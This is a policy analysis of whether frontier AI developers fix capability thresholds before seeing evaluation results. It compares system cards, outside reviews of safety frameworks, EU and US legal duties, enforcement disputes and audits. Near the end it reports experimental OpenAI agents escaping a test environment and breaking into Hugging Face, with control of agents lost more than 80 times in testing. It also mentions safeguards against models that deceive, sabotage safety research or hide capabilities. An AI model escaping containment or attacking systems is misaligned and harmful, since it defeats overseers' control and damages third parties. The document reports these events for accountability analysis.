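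But METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and "dramatically accelerated" is not the same as "twice as fast". The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's work is useful independent evidence about the model's abilities, but it does not confirm that the figure was below two.

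### The verdicts side by side

| Release and criterion | When the criterion was public | Reason for the verdict | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May: CB-2 | Narrowed in policy version 3.3; the card calls this a clarification | No advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model | Risk judged by comparison | Reinterpreted criterion appeared with the results |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September: Critical cyber level | April 2025, in the Preparedness Framework | New exploits against a hardened browser and operating system | Reached | General threshold applied by judgement |
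| GPT-6 Astra: High biology level | Partly in earlier system cards | Above the threshold on three tests of four | Treated as reached | Partly a criterion fixed earlier; no stated rule for combining the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra: Critical biology level | Three of four test thresholds first appeared on 3 September | Below the threshold on all four tests | Not reached | New criterion appeared with the results, but older tests agree |
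| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September: CB-2 | Updated threshold listed in August | Modest difference from Mythos 5.1 | Not reached | General threshold applied by judgement |
| Claude Opus 5.5: twofold acceleration | Updated threshold listed in August | Internal measures and outside testing | Not reached | Numerical threshold applied by judgement |

None of the six is a clear case of a developer writing down a complete, dated rule and then applying it. The High biology level comes closest, because its tests had scores attached and OpenAI had used at least some of them before.

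A reader could apply the same four steps to other developers only as far as their frameworks allow. For a Meta model released under the April 2026 framework, the reader would check whether any result on the simple hacking challenges reached 75% and, if so, whether Meta had finished the harder tests before deployment. The reader would also need to know which challenges Meta had used.

For Google DeepMind, the search would usually end at the second step, because its framework does not include the alert thresholds. For xAI, the release date matters most, because a reader can compare a Grok model's results with the two numerical limits only if xAI released the model before 30 June 2026.

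### What the AI Office may have that the public does not

The classification in the table describes the public record, so "no published criterion" does not mean that the developer had none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU Code, and any of them may have given the AI Office an unpublished score, margin or rule for combining tests in a Model Report, which is a separate document from the system card.

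In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests they block. The summary does not give the margin's size before or after the change, so the public cannot check whether it widened. If Anthropic has recorded both sizes in a Model Report, the AI Office can make that check.

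Even with these documents, the Office might not be able to tell whether a developer set a threshold before seeing the test result. The Code requires dates and reasons for changes to the Framework, but a developer may keep the thresholds for individual tests outside it, as OpenAI appears to do with its biology scores. The Office might then find the threshold and the result together in the Model Report, as readers do in the system card, and would need an earlier draft, a test plan or an internal message to find out which came first.

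## How outside reviewers graded the frameworks' criteria

Three organisations have compared developers' safety frameworks in detail: METR, the French nonprofit SaferAI, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They found that most leading developers have thresholds, but few of the thresholds are precise. None of the reviews tested whether a developer complied with the EU Code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Most of the documents they covered were voluntary policies that predate the compliance frameworks now in force.

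### What the reviewers read and how they scored it

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute placed companies' texts alongside the Code's measures in a series of indicator sheets. In December, METR compared twelve companies' policies without grading them. SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The most recent review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026.

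| Review | Documents | Method |
|---|---|---|
| METR, December 2025 | Twelve policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Notes which of nine elements each policy contains |
| Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | The same three, Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and xAI's framework of August 2025 | Describes each text beside a paraphrase of the Code |
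| Stelling and colleagues | The same twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's 3.0 | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Letter grades from a panel of seven experts |

On SaferAI's scale, 0% means a framework does not mention a practice and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that promises it. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and call them aspirational. A low score therefore shows how far a company is from those industries' practice, and doesn't mean the company has broken any AI law. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

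The institute's panel did its own scoring in 2026, but it used SaferAI's four indicators for frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Agreement between the two reviews therefore supports their findings less than agreement between fully independent reviewers would.

### Most companies have a threshold

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The count was generous because any threshold was enough. For example, a model reaches G42's biology threshold when its capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", and Magic describes its levels as "illustrative".

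The Future of Life Institute's November sheets look more like a legal comparison, but their paraphrase of Measure 4.1 differs from the Code. In the paraphrase, signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for every risk they identify. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities and allows other criteria for some risks. The paraphrase also omits the duty to have a tier that the model has not reached. A company could therefore look deficient on the sheet while complying with the Code, or look compliant on the sheet while falling short of the Code.

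The Future of Life Institute found no public framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But its sheet on decision-making records that Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator when a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold, so Z.ai apparently has a threshold that it has not published. The 2026 panel gave Mistral an F for having no published framework, but Mistral may have given an unpublished one to the AI Office.

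### Few thresholds are precise

SaferAI distinguishes a company's *risk tolerance* (the most risk it will accept) from its thresholds (the signs that a model is approaching that level). The table gives SaferAI's scores for both and for justification, meaning the company's reasons for thinking that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within its tolerance. The last column gives the 2026 panel's grade for the whole framework.

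| Company | Risk tolerance | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Justification | Overall SaferAI score | Panel's grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 16% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 24% | – |
| Meta | 22% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 7% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 18% | – |
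| Amazon | 7% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18% | – |
| xAI | 13% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 3% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 16% | – |
| Magic | 9% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 11% | – |
| Naver | 3% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 8% | – |

The panel also graded four companies outside SaferAI's list. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D- and DeepSeek received F, as Mistral did.

The overall score is a poor guide to the quality of a company's acceptance criteria. Anthropic ranks first overall because it scores well on governance and safeguards, but Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Magic score higher on risk tolerance. Meta scores highest on risk tolerance because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk.

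To get a full score, a company would have to state both a severity and a probability. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company states both. xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI mentions thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars, but neither gives the probability above which it would find the risk unacceptable. The American laws' definition of catastrophic risk also lacks a probability threshold.

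Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 23% on risk tolerance. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but this would help little with risk tolerance because even the best existing practices are weak.

The frameworks do somewhat better on thresholds than on tolerances. The most exact threshold that SaferAI singles out is OpenAI's for AI that improves AI. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for numerical thresholds, usually because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

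xAI's low score needs explaining, since its August 2025 framework contained the two numerical limits described earlier. SaferAI gives the company 10% for numerical thresholds and 0% for numerical targets for safeguards. The second score is defensible under a strict reading of the criterion, which asks for a safeguard target matched to each capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute likewise noted that xAI had not tied its limits to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. But Stelling and colleagues go further and write that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's rule that a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

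SaferAI's combined scores for some companies also do not match their components. NVIDIA's combined score for thresholds is 15%, although none of its three components is above 10% and a weighted average cannot exceed its highest component. By SaferAI's weights, these errors would change an overall score by only about half a point, but that is enough to make Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind meaningless.

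The Future of Life Institute says in its discussion of frameworks that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", but in its summary it says more mildly that updated frameworks "sometimes lack" quantitative thresholds. It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. OpenAI already describes its tiers as measurable, so it and the institute evidently understand the word differently. The institute's advice fits the strict reading of "measurable" in the Code, but it concerns good practice. The institute gave its panel the Code and the state laws as background and did not ask it to judge compliance.

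One of the panel's reviewers objected that Meta leaves "thresholds undisclosed". Meta had left some thresholds unset, but it had published its 75% figure for hacking challenges before the panel's cut-off date. The panel gave xAI a D based on evidence up to 3 June, four weeks before xAI removed both its numerical limits, so xAI's current framework might get a lower grade.

### Whether companies justify their thresholds

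Google DeepMind scored highest for justification, at 50%, but only 4% for risk tolerance. It explains why models at certain levels need stronger security. For instance, someone who stole a model that could speed up AI research might use it to build still more powerful models. Google does not say exactly when a model reaches these levels, however.

No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk below a stated tolerance. Companies also revealed little about how they chose their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. Anthropic shared its more specific list of worrying capabilities only with selected bodies, such as government AI safety institutes. OpenAI did not explain how it defined its thresholds.

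These reviews cannot show whether a threshold is set at the right level. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. On their scale, the invented 400-hour cyber tier discussed earlier would score as well as the 40-hour one.

### Who decides, and how firmly

In its sheet on Measure 4.2, the Code's rule on when a developer may proceed, the Future of Life Institute mostly records who takes the decision:

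- **Anthropic:** the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the matter then goes to the board and a separate trust.
- **OpenAI:** an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders may reject. A board committee can reverse their decision.
- **Google DeepMind:** internal councils approve a response plan. The institute took their names from version 2.0 of the framework, and version 3.0 no longer gives them.
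- **Meta:** a leadership team decides, but Meta does not say who belongs to it.
- **xAI:** the framework does not define how the company reaches a decision.

SaferAI found the same emphasis on procedure, with ten of the twelve companies scoring 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to release a model. Developers are therefore much more willing to say who will judge a result than to say what result would stop a release.

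The reviews differ most on companies' commitments to pause. METR says Google DeepMind has conditions for halting both deployment and development. Stelling and colleagues score it 10% for its commitment to pause when safeguards fall short, and one of the 2026 panellists said Google had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. METR recorded whether Google had written any condition for halting, while the others judged how firmly it had committed.

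### Whether companies kept to their thresholds

SaferAI did not examine system cards or internal practice, so its scores do not show whether companies followed their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, however, report that xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its framework after a model had exceeded them. The February 2025 draft contained the thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

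The results may not have caused the removal, since the document was a draft and xAI may have had other reasons for changing it. But setting a criterion in advance makes this kind of change visible. People outside xAI could see that Grok 4 failed a criterion the company had once set only because the February draft included it. xAI also released the model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

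Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise in version 3.0 of its framework, released in September 2025. It replaced version 2.0's two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single general description. It also changed the AI research threshold from acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They contrast this with Anthropic, which removed its pledge to pause in February 2026 and explained the decision at length.

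Neither SaferAI's 65 criteria nor METR's nine elements cover whether a company set its threshold before it knew its test results. METR does record whether a policy has a procedure for updates, and all twelve policies have one. A company could therefore do well in either review with a precise threshold that it wrote after its tests.

### The case for leaving room

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. For the first time, xAI did not reply. The survey gathered evidence for the panel before it gave its grades, so the companies were not responding to the grades.

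People defend vague or adjustable thresholds mainly on the grounds that the science is immature, and some add that rigid commitments can distort a developer's assessments. Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They write that flexible language may be appropriate if a framework mainly helps a company develop its own methods, but is a defect if the framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account. SB 53's duty to comply with the framework makes the second purpose hard to avoid.

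The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has offered a second defence, which is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Critics reply that if companies measure their own risk against their competitors', each one that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's panel sided with the critics, and one member said that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both sides have a point, but a developer that expects to relax its threshold when a rival releases a similar model could at least state in advance what the rival would have to do and how far the threshold would move.

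## How regulators can check and enforce a criterion set in advance

To show that a developer set a criterion in advance, a regulator needs to know when the developer adopted the criterion and when it first learned the result. The EU Code and the American laws produce a fairly good record of when criteria were adopted, at least for those in the framework itself, but they do much less to record when the developer learned the result. Even with both dates, a regulator can act only if the developer broke a duty, and a vague criterion is hard to break. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it brought both of its claims under laws that are older and more general than SB 53.

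### What the records can show

| Record | Who can see it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number, date and changelog (EU Code) | AI Office | When and why the developer says it changed the Framework | Whether it already knew the result |
| Unredacted Framework, due within five business days of confirmation (EU Code) | AI Office | The exact wording by that day | Any threshold kept in another document |
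| Records of key decisions (Measure 10.1 of the Code) | AI Office, on request | Who chose a threshold, and when | What those people had already heard informally |
| Published justification for a change (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | Everyone | The developer's stated reason | The exact day of the change |
| Unredacted text, kept for five years (SB 53) | The developer, and the Attorney General if he obtains it | The wording behind a redaction | Any threshold that was never in the framework |
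| Employee reports | Whoever receives them | What staff knew, and when | Whether the documents support the account |

The AI Office's early access is the most useful of these. A developer writes its own changelog and could misdate an entry, but it can't alter a document unnoticed once officials have seen it. (The Code entitles the Office to "access", so officials would be wise to keep a copy.)

Suppose a developer confirms a Framework on 1 March 2027 that sets a tier at a score of 60% on a biology test, and gives the Office access by 8 March. If its records show that it first ran the test on 10 May, the Office can be confident that the developer set the tier before it had the result. But if the developer also tried the test on an unfinished model in February, it may have chosen 60% with that score in mind, and the Office could not tell this from the Framework.

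Officials can use the Framework to find such early results. Under Measure 1.1 in the European Commission's text, the Framework must describe and justify the "trigger points" at which the developer runs lighter evaluations, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. If a developer has said that it tests halfway through training, an official can ask for the halfway scores. A developer that has none would have to explain why it skipped a test listed in its Framework.

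California's record-keeping requirements are weaker. The five-year rule in the state's code covers only text that a developer redacted from a published document, and the same section doesn't require the developer to keep test logs or drafts. If a developer never put its 50% threshold in the framework, the rule doesn't cover that threshold, because the developer didn't redact it. As in New York, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use may help regulators date a result.

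A developer can keep a threshold secret and still prove later that it had written the threshold down by a certain date. It puts the threshold in a file with some random text, computes a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any character in the file changes), and publishes the code. If a regulator later asks for the file, the regulator can check that it produces the same code. The random text stops outsiders from working out the threshold by trying every percentage. A match proves only that the file existed when the code was published, so a dishonest developer could publish codes for several thresholds and later reveal the convenient one. To prevent this, the developer would have to label each code with the test it belongs to. None of the three instruments requires anything like this procedure.

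Employees can often supply a date missing from the documents, because the person who ran a test knows when colleagues first saw the score. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for reporting risks and bans retaliation against covered employees, broadly those who work on the most serious risks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these employees can sue over retaliation, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of the Act's other duties. In Europe, the Code refers to the EU's whistleblower directive and to the article of the AI Act that applies it. An employee may misremember or hold a grudge, so a regulator would want a log or a message to support the account.

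### Powers and penalties

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney general |
| Since when | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |

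The Commission has the widest powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it may request documents and information, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The Commission could therefore ask when a developer adopted each threshold and when it first ran each test. A false answer would expose the developer to a fine, even though the Code does not require it to set the threshold before testing.

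The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that must publish a framework, because that duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The American penalties could add up if one release involved several violations, but a court would have to decide how to count the violations. New York's maximums are a tenth of those in the version of its law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025.

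SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone does not exempt a careless claim.

These bans could cover a lie about when thresholds were set. If a developer writes in a system card that it chose its thresholds before testing, but its records show that it chose them a week after the result, the statement is false and arguably material. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so it does not protect a developer that broke its own framework while honestly believing that it had complied.

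### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, presents both sides of the dispute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that a High cybersecurity rating triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

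OpenAI replied that this misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its intention. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

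Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if autonomy was a condition, OpenAI could not show that the model lacked it, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release.

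OpenAI's reading may be right. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is probably less able to cause trouble unsupervised, so requiring both abilities makes some sense. But OpenAI published its clarification in the same document as the results it affected, so a reader can't tell which came first.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model's abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability, yet accepted indirect tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked it. The company could defend the difference if the autonomy results were much clearer than the cybersecurity results.

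To win a case, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. In its quoted reply, OpenAI disputes what the text means, not its legal status, but the company did not announce its separate compliance framework until 28 May. The Attorney General would then have to show that the text required the safeguards and that OpenAI left them out. The ambiguity would help OpenAI most against a claim that it had lied about complying, because it could say that its reading was reasonable.

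The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty has followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

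### Does enforcement reward vagueness?

The clearer a criterion is, the less a regulator has to prove. Suppose a model scores 57% on a cyber test and its developer releases it without extra safeguards. Under three invented rules, the regulator's task would be very different:

- **"We will not release a model that scores 50% or more on this test until we restrict its cyber functions to vetted users."** The regulator needs the score, the release date and proof that anyone could use the functions.
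- **"We will add safeguards if a model gives attackers significant help."** The regulator needs experts to testify that the help was significant, and the developer will call experts who disagree.
- **"We consider test results and apply appropriate safeguards."** The regulator would have to show that the developer ignored the results or that no reasonable person could call its safeguards appropriate.

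OpenAI's disputed rule was closest to the second. It was specific enough for critics to allege a breach, which they could hardly have done with the third, but too unclear for anyone to prove the breach from public documents. A cautious company lawyer might well conclude that OpenAI should have promised less in its framework.

How much a developer gains from a vague criterion depends on the jurisdiction. In Europe, the Code requires tiers to be measurable, so a vague tier may itself fall short of the Code, and the AI Office can object to the document before any model reaches the tier. New York's duty to describe thresholds "in detail" may support a similar objection. California's law, SB 53, provides much less basis for one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape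 how the state manages AI risk for years. If officials accept very general frameworks now, they will find it harder to demand more detail later.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that vague assurances still carry some legal risk. The state argues that the company's broad promises about monitoring and secure testing were misleading because events contradicted them. A threshold of "significant help" is safer for a developer than a promise of constant oversight, because a test score can't contradict the threshold as plainly as events can contradict the promise.

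### The lawsuits of November 2026

California's case concerns a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the end of September, served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. Bonta sued on 16 November.

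According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is not suing under SB 53, although the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. But it also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties. Those broader remedies may be why the state chose the older laws.

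The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. A written rule fixed in advance would be valuable evidence here. If a company's policy says that it will halt a test as soon as an agent reaches the open internet, a court can compare the date of the first escape with the date the company halted the test. Without such a rule, the state has to persuade the court that the attack was foreseeable and the precautions were unreasonable.

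The case also shows how hard it can be to get the records. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on any of this. But to prove that a company set a threshold after seeing a result, a regulator would need the kind of internal record in dispute here, and a company has good reasons to resist handing it over.

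Four advocacy groups had sued four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the groups want a halt to further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They can't sue for a breach of SB 53 itself, so the Unfair Competition Law is an obvious alternative, but it requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice.

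### What independent audits could add

An auditor with access to a developer's files could compare the history of each threshold with the test logs, which the public can't do. The audit could also cover thresholds outside the framework, including the performance levels that OpenAI sets but doesn't publish. The auditor could interview the people who chose the thresholds without waiting for one of them to complain.

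Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups this law with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026, a year after its Legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

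An audit's value depends on whether auditors judge if the criteria are adequate or only check that the developer followed them. Measure 1.3 of the EU Code separates these two questions but leaves both to the developer. A signatory must consider whether its Framework is adequate and list each time it failed to adhere to it since the last reassessment, with the reasons. That list would be a good starting point for an outside auditor or for an information request from the AI Office.

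Checking adherence is easier, and it is probably the kind of check that state laws of this type will lead to, because they let each developer write its own framework. But a developer would pass every such audit if its cyber tier were so high that no model would reach it for years, or if its framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

To judge whether a criterion is good enough, an auditor needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Code nor the California and New York laws provide one. Auditors who invented their own would in effect be setting policy, and two audit firms might reach opposite conclusions about the same criterion. Developers could then choose the more lenient firm.

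As a more modest option between these two, the law could require auditors to report every criterion that is too unclear for them to tell whether the developer met it, and every threshold that the developer adopted or changed after seeing a relevant result. Auditors could do both without judging what level of risk is acceptable. Reporting unclear criteria would discourage vagueness, because a vague framework would get a bad audit, whereas now it gets no scrutiny. Reporting late thresholds would tell readers when the developer set the threshold and when it saw the result, two dates they usually don't have.

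Finding independent auditors may be difficult. Ziosi concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. The later jobs of three contributors to the same report suggest how small the field is. One has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries. A yearly audit may also come many months after a release. If a developer moved a threshold in January so that a model would pass, the auditor might not report it until the following winter, after the developer had replaced the model.
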